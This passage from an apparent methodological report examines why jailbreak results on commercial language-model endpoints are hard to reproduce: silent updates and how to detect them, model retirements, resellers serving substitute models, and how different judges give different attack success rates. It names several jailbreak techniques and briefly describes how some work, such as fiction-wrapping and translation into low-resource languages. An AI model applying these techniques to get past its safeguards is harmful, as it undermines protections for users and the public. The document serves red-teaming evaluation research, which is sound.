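Chauvin and colleagues then sent hourly requests to 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers over more than four months. They could not track every endpoint for the whole period, so monitoring totaled 42.8 endpoint-years. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint-year, across 29 endpoints and seven providers. Two of the 37 were on free endpoints whose paid versions changed too, so there may have been only 35 separate events.

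Thirty-four of the 37 changes were on open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but the rates also differ. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which mainly sell access to closed models, had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.27 per endpoint per year. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year. Published weights don't guarantee a stable target when somebody else runs them. A team can avoid the problem by downloading the weights, running them itself, and recording its software and settings.

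If changes arrive at a constant rate r, the chance that an endpoint goes t years without one is e^(−rt). At 0.86 changes a year, about 65% of endpoints would go six months without a change, and about 42% would go a year. Six months is a fairly short gap between an experiment and someone else's attempt to repeat it. The 0.86 figure is an average over very different providers. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint-year, and at that rate only 11% of its endpoints would go a year without a change.

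OpenAI's endpoints had no detected changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If each endpoint changed an average of 0.43 times a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no changes in that time, so the data can't rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. At that rate, about a third of endpoints would change within a year.

Nobody has confirmed what happened in most of these cases. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes they had found earlier. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Some of the 37 changes may not matter to a jailbreak researcher. In one case, at the provider Chutes, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer,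 which converts between text and tokens.

The monitoring also missed changes, some of them deliberately. To avoid false alarms in the field, Chauvin and colleagues compared one day's replies with the next day's instead of using the permutation test. They flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the made-up example above, with an S of 0.25, would not have been flagged. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, but that sensitivity does not apply to the field figures, and 0.86 a year may well be too low if changes of all sizes are counted.

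Tests that need log probabilities could not be run on most endpoints. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic among the companies that did not offer log probabilities in March 2025.

For jailbreak research, the test's worst gap is that it can't detect changes to external safeguards. The letter "x" doesn't trigger a filter for harmful content, so a provider could replace the filter entirely without changing the log probabilities. The lack of detected changes at OpenAI is therefore little evidence that its filters stayed the same. The two studies took place more than a year apart, but even if they had coincided, this result wouldn't conflict with the drop on GPT-3.5 that Chao and colleagues reported.

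The same gap may have appeared in 2025. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that regularly asks models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues and records the refusals. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse Israel-related text substantially more often, with no announcement from OpenAI. Chauvin and colleagues were sampling GPT-4.1 that month and detected no change. Perhaps OpenAI adjusted a filter, or changed the model too little to reach Chauvin and colleagues' detection threshold. The increase may also have been partly chance, because refusals were rare (between 1.2% and 3.9% of requests, depending on the model) and a few extra ones can noticeably raise the rate for a single topic.

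### Tests that need only text

In their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues detect model changes without log probabilities. They look for "border inputs", short prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the model always picks its top token, but rounding differences can change which of the two that is, so the same prompt sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the weights usually makes the model produce the same token every time, so the monitor only has to check whether both tokens still appear. About 78% of the 131 endpoints they tested had at least one usable prompt.

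A later study followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. This is weak evidence that changes have become more common, because the period was short, the endpoints were among the cheapest available, and the detection rule was different. One of the eight changes can be checked in Together AI's public changelog, which records that the company redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model of twice the size. Although the company disclosed this change, a harness that kept calling the old name would have continued to work and would have logged the wrong target.

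Other tests check whether an endpoint is serving the advertised model. Model equality testing compares two batches of replies to the same prompts, one from the endpoint and the other from a trusted copy of the model or from the same endpoint at an earlier date. For any two replies, it counts the positions at which they have the same token. If both batches come from the same model, replies from different batches should match at about as many positions as replies within a batch. The test statistic is the average match within the first batch, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. A permutation test gives the p-value.

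The test is easy to apply but misses small changes. When Cai and colleagues tried it on a smaller model quantized to 8 bits, it usually detected the change about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. It did better on a larger model, though less well when only some of the replies came from the quantized version. The researchers also trained text classifiers to tell quantized models from the originals, and these were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

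Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare an endpoint's replies with those of a local copy of the model. For each prompt, they take one reply from the endpoint and many from the local copy, and score every reply by how far down the local model's list of likely tokens its words tend to fall. They then rank the endpoint's reply among the local ones. If the two models are the same, these ranks will spread evenly from lowest to highest across prompts, which they check with a standard statistical test. In their experiments, this method was more reliable than model equality testing at detecting quantization, fine-tuning and a hidden system prompt that encouraged jailbroken answers. It also works with ordinary prompts, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognize the audit and send those requests to the genuine model.

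A provider might also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by scoring how improbable each reply is under a local copy of the claimed model. It fits one temperature to the whole batch to absorb differences in the provider's settings, then counts the replies that still score more than three standard deviations above what is expected. The endpoint fails if that count is higher than differences in settings would explain. With 200 replies, the test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. In the settings where Mei and colleagues compared all three tests, the two just described detected no substitutions, although the researchers had to adapt both for the comparison.

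API-TAIL did worst at detecting the previous release of the claimed model. In one of its 16 settings, with long replies from the developer's own platform, it almost never detected that release when it answered a tenth of the requests. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know which version a jailbreak was tested on.

| Method | What it needs | What it detects best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
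| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities and earlier replies | Very small changes to the model | Most endpoints don't return log probabilities |
| Border inputs | Text and earlier replies | Small changes, at low cost | About a fifth of endpoints had no usable prompt |
| Model equality testing | Text, plus earlier replies or a trusted copy | Replacement by a clearly different model | Often misses quantization |
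| Rank-based test | Text and the model's weights | Quantization, fine-tuning, hidden system prompts | Can't be used on closed models |
| API-TAIL | About 200 text replies and the weights | Substitution of some requests | Can't be used on closed models; ignores most changes in decoding settings |

The last two methods don't help with most published jailbreak results, which concern closed models such as GPT-4o. The first two, and model equality testing when there is no trusted copy, work on closed models only if somebody saved replies before the change. A researcher who first suspects a silent update after a failed reproduction is usually too late to collect them.

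An endpoint can also pass API-TAIL and still give a different attack success rate, because the test is designed to allow changes in temperature and word penalties. That suits a customer checking whether the provider is cheating, but a jailbreak researcher needs to know about those changes too.

### Evidence on attack success rates

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of changes in a commercial model, included a jailbreak test of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Each version received 100 sensitive questions, both directly and inside the "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian" jailbreak prompt. With the jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 barely changed, from 100% to 96%.

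OpenAI had released the two versions in the study as separate dated snapshots, so the drop from 78% to 31% came from an announced change. Later papers often cite the study as evidence of drift, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the versions were "explicitly not the same version". The study is still a useful warning about aliases, because anyone whose alias moved from one snapshot to the other would have seen the same drop under an unchanged name.

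*JailbreakRadar* (2024) ran a set of attacks every two weeks against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without specifying a snapshot. On GPT-3.5, the success rates of all the attacks except PAIR declined around February 16, 2024, when the name began pointing to the January snapshot. Smaller fluctuations followed, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI was still updating the model. But they had no independent way to detect an update, and attack success rates also vary by chance from run to run, so the later fluctuations aren't good evidence of further updates.

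An earlier study, *Do Anything Now* (2023), investigated this kind of drop. Jailbreak prompts that people had shared online worked about equally well on the first two GPT-3.5 snapshots it tested but mostly failed on the November 2023 one. When the researchers put harmless questions, such as the sum of 1 and 1, inside the failed prompts, the model still refused, so it was evidently reacting to the jailbreak text and not to the request. The researchers suspected an undisclosed safeguard, which is plausible, though OpenAI could have achieved the same result by training the model on such prompts.

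Resellers provide the clearest link between hidden differences in an endpoint and its jailbreak results. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that offer access to official models through undocumented routes, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers. They ran four jailbreak attacks through three of the resellers and through the official endpoints, and used a judge model to score how harmful each answer was. With FlipAttack, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average harmfulness score was 0.90 on Google's endpoint and about 0.67 at each of the three resellers.

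Some resellers apparently serve a different model from the one they name. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 endpoints with a fingerprinting method, which identifies a model by its replies to a fixed set of questions, and 11 appeared to serve the wrong model. The three Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints all matched the right one, but their replies to the jailbreak requests differed from Google's in model equality testing. So an endpoint can pass an identity check and still give a very different result under attack, perhaps because of a system prompt, a filter or a decoding setting.

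Zhang and colleagues compared different sellers of one model, though, rather than one endpoint before and after a change. No published study appears to have measured an attack's success rate on an endpoint before and after a silent update. The evidence that such updates matter for jailbreaks is therefore indirect. Endpoints do change without notice, and the same kinds of changes can alter the success rate when researchers make them on purpose. It is unknown how often unannounced changes have this effect, and many of the 37 suspected changes may not have affected refusals.

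The missing experiment would not be expensive. A team could run log-probability tracking on an endpoint for a few cents a year, send it a fixed set of jailbreak prompts every week and store the answers. It could also put harmless questions inside the same jailbreaks, to detect a safeguard that tracking with the letter "x" would miss. To measure how much the success rate varies when nothing has changed, the team could send the same prompts to a copy of an open model on its own hardware, with fixed software. The main difficulty is having to start before an update, without knowing when or whether one will come.

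## Retired models and preserved weights

Unlike a silent update, a model's retirement is announced in advance. The provider recommends a replacement and sets a shutdown date. OpenAI calls the model "deprecated" until that date. A deprecated model still answers requests, so this is the last chance to rerun an old experiment on it or collect answers for later use. After the shutdown, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to the old name return an error, which keeps researchers from unknowingly testing the wrong model.

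### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, but previews may get only two weeks. It doesn't always keep to this. On October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice that GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots would shut down on January 14, 2027. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI lists no reason for this shutdown. A thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum describes it as "without required notice".

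Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before retiring a model. An older version of its *Model Deprecations* page listed six months. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice before retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026. Peer review often takes longer than that, so a model can be retired between a paper's submission and its publication.

The retirement date also depends on where researchers accessed the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own platforms in April 2026, but Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* gives August 23 as the shutdown date there, with access for existing customers only. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available through the API (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers who tested a jailbreak in ChatGPT therefore lost access to their original test setup months earlier than those who used the API.

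Sometimes a model is still available but the settings used in the original experiment are not. Anthropic's API version of October 21, 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature. A team that wants to repeat an experiment at temperature zero has to use one of the earlier API versions, which still accept the setting for some older models.

### The 30 targets, looked up

Fang and colleagues list a target and a judge for each of the 30 attacks they rebuilt, so one can check what has happened to those models since. This is how the targets stood on December 5, 2026, on the providers' own platforms:

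| Target | Attacks | Snapshots | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | May 2024 | Shut down October 23, 2026 |
| | | August and November 2024 | Open until January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | All, including Turbo and previews | Shut down by October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | April 2025 | Open until January 14, 2027 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | June and October 2024 | Retired October 28, 2025 |

(For the October 2026 shutdowns, the evidence is that OpenAI had scheduled them and no longer lists those models as upcoming.)

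Fang and colleagues give only general names such as "GPT-4o", without a snapshot. This doesn't matter for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since every snapshot of both is gone. But for GPT-4o, readers can't tell whether the target still exists unless the attack's own paper names the snapshot. The paper's date doesn't identify the snapshot either. TAP first appeared in December 2023, five months before the earliest GPT-4o snapshot, so its GPT-4o result must come from a later revision of the paper.

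Ten of the 30 targets are no longer available, one still is, and the availability of the other 19 is uncertain. None will be available after January 14. Mousetrap's target became unavailable about eight months after the attack was published. EquaCode, the newest of the attacks, will have been out for just over a year by January 14.

Providers' records aren't always reliable. In a reply to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* of April 2026, a user pointed out that one GPT-4 preview listed for closure in October had already closed in March. A retired model may also remain available elsewhere. Fang and colleagues ran EquaCode, which appeared in December 2025, against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had retired that model that October, so presumably another platform was still serving it.

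The audit also makes the situation look worse than it is, because Fang and colleagues chose the most recent GPT model when a paper reported several targets. Some of these papers may well include results on open-weight models too, and those results can still be checked.

Judge models are also retired. In the original papers, 25 of the 30 attacks used an OpenAI model as the judge. Thirteen used GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI has retired, and 12 used GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, which it will retire in January. Of the other five, two used open-weight Llama models and three used human judges. In early December 2026, at most 15 of the 30 experiments could still be run as published, with both the original target and the original judge.

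The January shutdown will also affect Fang and colleagues' comparison of ten models, because GPT-4o judged every answer in it. Nobody will be able to add an eleventh model under the same judge. Their harness saves each answer, though, so a later team with access to those files could use one replacement judge to re-judge the old answers and judge the new ones.

### Uncheckable results

When a model is shut down, researchers can no longer check results obtained on it, even by testing its replacement, though the results may still be true. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* explains that when a rerun on a newer model fails, researchers can't tell whether the cause is a difference between the models or a flaw in the original paper.

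Of the six matched reproductions that were off by more than ten points, three (ReNeLLM, SCP and JailExpert) targeted GPT-4. SCP's paper, for instance, reported 91.8%, and the rebuilt version got 80.0%. One of these figures may be wrong, or some unreported setting may explain the gap, but no one can now test GPT-4 again to find out.

The other three disagreements involve GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. ISA, one of the attacks, has a published success rate of 72% on GPT-4.1 and a reproduced rate of 56%. Fang and colleagues suspect that details such as message formatting and the limit on answer length explain the difference. Someone could test that in an afternoon, but only until January 14.

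Saved outputs would preserve some of the evidence, but they are hard to find after a model is retired. In October 2026, a user of the OpenAI Developer Forum asked for archived outputs from the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had shut down two years earlier. A month later, no one had replied.

### Withdrawals at short notice

The best-known case of lost access is Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex three days later. AI Snake Oil found 96 papers with "Codex" in their abstracts and considered this an undercount, because it left out papers on other sites and unfinished work. The count could also be too high, since an abstract can mention Codex without reporting an experiment on it. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, noted that the model had been in a free beta for over a year,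 which may explain why OpenAI gave so little notice.

After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access to its Codex model, code-davinci-002. AI Snake Oil objected that the company alone decided who qualified, and that it offered access only "for a limited period of time" without saying how long. OpenAI's records list two shutdown dates for the model, March 23, 2023 and January 4, 2024, and the second probably marks the end of researchers' access. Notice periods have become much longer since. In early 2023, OpenAI kept its snapshots for only three months, whereas the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 lasted more than three years.

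A government order can still cut off access to a model without the usual notice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them, after learning of a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

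Anthropic hadn't retired either model, but Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a different safeguard. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of the difference within days. Anthropic later rewrote and retrained the biology classifier too, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

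For jailbreak research, the changed classifier matters more than the 19 days without access. Anyone who measured an attack between June 9 and June 12 tested a service that no longer exists, even though the model's name is the same and Anthropic reported no change to its weights. A success rate for "Fable 5" therefore means little without a test date. Anthropic also says that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a reader who knew the exact weights still wouldn't know which safeguards the attack was tested against.

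### What keeping the weights achieves

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* lists restrictions on research among the downsides of retiring models. Anthropic still retires them because the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number, while storing weights is cheap. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi called the steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs" but added that practical access remained unsolved.

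Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights means that Claude 3.5 Sonnet should still exist, so someone could in principle check Mousetrap's published 87% result one day. The main limitation is that the promise doesn't let anyone do so now. Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

So far Anthropic has done this only for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company says it intends to grant requests liberally, but it doesn't commit to keeping other models available in the same way. It chose Opus 3 largely for its character and its popularity with users. Someone choosing a model for jailbreak research would probably have picked one that more papers had attacked.

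Other access schemes don't solve this problem. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown through its sales team, which probably puts this out of reach for most academics. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) describes a far more generous program, but it offers the company's most advanced models, and reproducing earlier results requires the old ones. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) records that Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, employee-level access in 2024. Such arrangements can support excellent research, but they don't let researchers without that access check published results.

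Even if researchers could query the old weights, they might not reproduce the old attack success rate, because Anthropic's commitment covers the weights and a record of interviews with the model, but not the service around them. If the company brought Fable 5 back in 2030, it would have to choose whether to run the launch version of its classifiers or a later one, assuming it had kept them all.

None of these policies commits a provider to preserving a whole service. A reasonable objection to doing so is that a working copy of an old service would include weaknesses the provider has since fixed, though the provider could limit access to vetted researchers. Access to the weights alone would still be valuable. If an attack failed on the original service but succeeded on the bare weights, that would suggest a filter had blocked it, which outsiders usually can't establish for commercial models.

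### Open weights as a substitute

With open weights, researchers don't depend on the provider. A team downloads the files and records their hash, a short string calculated from the contents. If even one number in the weights changes, the hash almost certainly changes, so a later team can confirm that it has the same model. The team still has to run the model itself, and because the hash covers only the weights, it also has to record the software and settings it used.

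The Llama judges in the audit, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 70B, scored the answers in the MAJIC and AIR papers. Anyone with the files can keep using them after every hosted judge on the list has closed. Four of the ten models in Fang and colleagues' comparison also have open weights, so researchers will still be able to run 120 of its 300 combinations of attack and model, though not with the GPT-4o judge.

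An open model may be a poor guide to the systems people use. According to the Future of Life Institute, the open weights from OpenAI, Google and xAI in November 2025 were all for "non-frontier" models, which aren't the ones these companies mainly sell. The 30 attacks succeeded about three times as often on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as on its open GPT-OSS-120B, even though the open model comes without the company's filters. Anyone using the open model as a stand-in would have concluded that OpenAI's commercial model was much safer than it was.

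Multiplying every rate by three wouldn't correct for this either, because the two models are vulnerable to different attacks. Researchers can use an open model to show that an attack works on that model, and later teams can check the claim for as long as somebody keeps the files. The result doesn't show what the attack does to a commercial service with different weights and filters.

The substitute is much better when the company deploys the same model that it publishes. A local copy then has the same weights as the public service, and the remaining differences come from the company's filters, prompts and software. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as having released frontier weights by November 2025.

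## How a change of judge changes the result

A team with the original weights, filters and prompts can still get a different attack success rate with a different judge, because the rate depends on what the judge counts as a success. Judges have changed a great deal since 2023, and many older ones measure something different from the newer ones, not just the same thing less accurately.

### What each kind of judge counts

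The 2023 paper on the GCG attack used the simplest kind of judge, keyword matching, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. This method takes little compute and anyone can repeat it exactly, but it also counts nonsense and empty replies as successes.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) labeled 5,506 outputs by hand as good, bad or unclear. For one of their best attacks on GPT-4, a tenth of the outputs were unclear. A judge that returns only 1 or 0 has to count each of these as either a success or a failure.

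Reading thousands of answers is slow, so researchers trained classifiers to judge them. The HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, checks whether an answer is an instance of the harmful behavior the user requested. Llama Guard checks answers against a list of prohibited categories and can miss harmful answers outside them.

Other researchers had a general-purpose language model judge the answers, using written instructions that vary widely. In one common version, GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a success. The judge in JailbreakRadar counts an answer as a success if the answer adds something to the prompt, gives some of the requested information or shows willingness to, and is relevant, even if it is incomplete or fictional.

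Rubrics such as StrongREJECT, whose scoring formula Nguyen and colleagues used, were a response to jailbreaks that get past a refusal but produce nothing useful. JADES, a later rubric, splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. JailMeter removes the parts of the answer that are irrelevant to the request, then checks whether the rest is a complete answer.

Human panels now mostly check the judging software, and they don't share a standard either. Huang and colleagues labeled an answer a success only if it was complete, clear and on topic. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), annotators rated the model's willingness to comply, so partial instructions and code that wouldn't run could both count as harmful. An answer with half the steps would be a failure for the first panel and a success for the second, so even a "true" success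 rate depends on how success is defined.

### The same attack at 96.0% and 2.7%

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. One attack translates each request into four languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translates the answers back into English. Across the 150 combinations of request and model, keyword matching counted 144 successes for this attack (96.0%), a trained classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and a rubric judge counted 4 (2.7%). The attack ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third.

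Much of the gap comes from responses that contain no refusal phrase but also give no help. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final responses to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

The rubric judge sometimes accepts more answers than the classifier or keyword matching does. For DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, the classifier counted no successes and the rubric judge counted 56 out of 150. With persuasive rewriting (PAP) on Vicuna, the rubric judge accepted answers to all 50 requests, while keyword matching accepted 46. Evidently, the rubric judge can rate an answer as useful even when it contains a refusal phrase.

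The difference between the judges' results may come partly from how answers were selected. Some attacks produced several answers per request. Keyword matching passed the request if any answer passed, whereas the classifier scored only one, which a separate model picked. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't check this rubric judge systematically against human labels. Still, the 31 translations make a figure close to 96% hard to defend.

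### Eight judges on 330 answers

Huang and colleagues ran eight existing judges on the same 330 answers that GPT-4o-mini had given to jailbreak prompts. The set excluded explicit refusals, and they labeled 73 of the answers (22.1%) as real successes. Five of the judges came from papers on attacks (DAN, I-FSJ, ADC, CodeAttack and PastTense) and three came from benchmarks.

They report each method's precision, which is the share of its successes that are real, and its recall, which is the share of real successes that it finds. From these one can calculate the attack success rate that each judge would have reported, by multiplying the true rate by recall and dividing by precision:

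| Judge | What it looks for | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|
| I-FSJ (keywords, then Llama Guard) | No refusal phrase, and a breach of Meta's safety policy | 0% |
| DAN (model judge) | A direct reply to the request | About 7% |
| StrongREJECT (rubric) | A specific and convincing answer | About 8% |
| Human labels | A complete, on-topic answer | 22% |
| HarmBench (model judge) | The requested harmful behavior | 34% |
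| CodeAttack (model judge) | A breach of OpenAI's usage policy | 35% |
| ADC (the HarmBench classifier) | The requested harmful behavior | 35% |
| PastTense (model judge) | Harmfulness and compliance | 42% |
| JailbreakRadar (model judge) | Any relevant contribution to the request | 92% |

The DAN and I-FSJ judges found none of the 73 real successes. JailbreakRadar's judge found 72 of them, but it also counted as successes 233 answers that Huang and colleagues considered failures. Not all of those 233 are mistakes, because JailbreakRadar deliberately counts partial help as success, so its 92% partly reflects a broader definition.

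Their own method, JailMeter, judged 97.3% of the answers correctly, and its implied success rate is also 22%. It had an advantage because the same team defined success for both the judge and the labels.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, later tested six judges on the same 330 answers and on 400 others. Five of them need a general-purpose language model, and Mu ran all five on a version of Qwen3.8-27B that doesn't refuse harmful material. JADES did best, with 95.2% accuracy on the 330 answers, and StrongREJECT came second with 93.0%. JailMeter finished behind both on its own data set.

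StrongREJECT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 37.5% when Huang and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o-mini to 85.0% in Mu's test. The rubric and the answers were the same. The main change was the model applying the rubric, though Mu also used a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0. GPT-4o-mini may have refused to score some of the answers, since the percentages that Huang and colleagues report for StrongREJECT fit 314 scored answers, not 330. A paper that names its judge only as "StrongREJECT" therefore omits an important detail, the model that applied the rubric.

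Judges sometimes agree. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, scored their strongest attacks on ten models with four judges. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B gave a 100% success rate for every model, keyword rules gave between 90% and 98%, and Llama Guard 2 gave between 86% and 98%. The choice of judge makes little difference when an attack gets a full answer to nearly every request, and matters most when many answers are vague, partial or off topic.

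### Correcting for a judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, one can work back from the observed success rate to the true one. Let p be the true rate, s the judge's sensitivity (the same thing as recall) and f its false-positive rate, the share of failed answers that it wrongly passes. Real successes make up a share p of the answers, and the judge passes a share s of those. Failures make up the other 1 − p, and it passes a share f of those. So:

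observed = sp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (observed − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

Suppose 40 of 100 answers are real successes. Judge A is lenient, with s = 0.95 and f = 0.20. It passes 38 of the 40 successes and 12 of the 60 failures, so the measured success rate is 50%. Judge B is strict, with s = 0.60 and f = 0.05. It passes 24 successes and 3 failures, so the measured rate is 27%. The correction gives (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 40% for A and (0.27 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 40% for B.

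Now suppose the true rate falls to 5% on a new model. Judge A reports 23.75% and Judge B reports 7.75%. The true fall is 35 points, but A shows a fall of about 26 and B about 19. With constant error rates, the observed change is the true change multiplied by s − f, so a judge understates progress but gets its direction right. A paper that used A on the old model and B on the new one would report a fall of about 42 points, which is larger than the true fall.

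False positives matter more as models get safer. In the example, Judge A would mark about 20% of a model's answers as harmful even if none of them were.

Real judges can be considerably worse than A and B. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the HarmBench classifier and three small chat models on 596 answers, each labeled by three people. Gao's figures imply that the majority of annotators considered 270 of the answers harmful, a true rate of 45.3%. They also imply the last two columns here:

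| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16.0% | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 12.6% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 0.6% | 3.0% |

Gao's three chat models were small, ran at reduced precision and used one set of instructions that Gao hadn't tuned, so these results don't show that language models in general miss most jailbreaks. The classifier also had an advantage, because HarmBench's creators had assembled these answers to validate it.

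Gao suggests the simpler correction of multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision. For the classifier this gives 44.1%, close to the true rate of 45.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B it lowers the rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, slightly further from the true rate, because the method corrects for false positives but not for successes the judge missed.

Precision also depends on the true rate, so precision measured on an old model may be wrong for a new one even if s and f stay the same. With a true rate of 5%, the HarmBench classifier would report about 20%, and only a quarter of the successes it counted would be real. Multiplying 20% by the old precision of 0.835 gives about 17%, more than three times the true rate, while the full formula gives the correct 5%.

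### Why error rates may not carry over

The full formula works only if s and f are accurate for the answers being judged, but researchers usually measure them on answers from another model.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of the answers from each system correctly, but it reports a success rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second because it makes different kinds of errors on them. These figures imply a true positive rate of s = 0.76 and a false positive rate of f = 0.16 on the first system, and s = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on the second.

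Suppose a team measures the judge's errors on the first system only and uses them to correct both rates. The first comes out at the correct 50%, but the second comes out at (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or about 73%. The correction widens a spurious gap of 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that dividing by s − f magnifies any mismatch, especially when the judge is poor. In an experiment with exam questions (not jailbreaks), a shared correction made the better of two models look worse, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out the truth.

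A judge can make more errors on one model than on another because the models write differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Claude 2.1 sometimes replied with a list of steps whose contents were blank placeholders. GPT-4, acting as the judge, scored these replies 10 out of 10, and the keyword rules also counted them as successful jailbreaks. Such false positives were rare on the other models.

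The error rates of a fixed judge can vary considerably. The HarmBench classifier had a false-positive rate of 16.0% and a recall of 97.4% on Gao's answers, compared with 21.0% and 84.9% on those of Huang and colleagues. Chao and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 26.8% in 2024, largely because the classifier flagged many harmless examples they had deliberately included. Some of this variation comes from differences in the annotators' standards, but the cause matters little to a team looking for values of s and f to borrow.

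Error rates measured on one set of answers can still help correct results on another. Applying Gao's error rates for the HarmBench classifier to its implied success rate of 35.2% on Huang and colleagues' answers gives a corrected rate of 23.6%, close to the human figure of 22.1%. This is partly luck. On the new answers, the classifier counted more failures as successes but also missed more successes, and the two changes nearly cancelled out, which nobody could have known without human labels.

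Error rates can also differ between subjects. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a judge made up of three automated evaluators against 600 human labels. The judge wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks, but it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, including 33% of those in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity. If half of the attempts in each subject succeeded and the judge made no false positives, it would report success rates of roughly 34% for biology and 44% for cybersecurity. A reader might wrongly conclude that the model is harder to jailbreak in biology.

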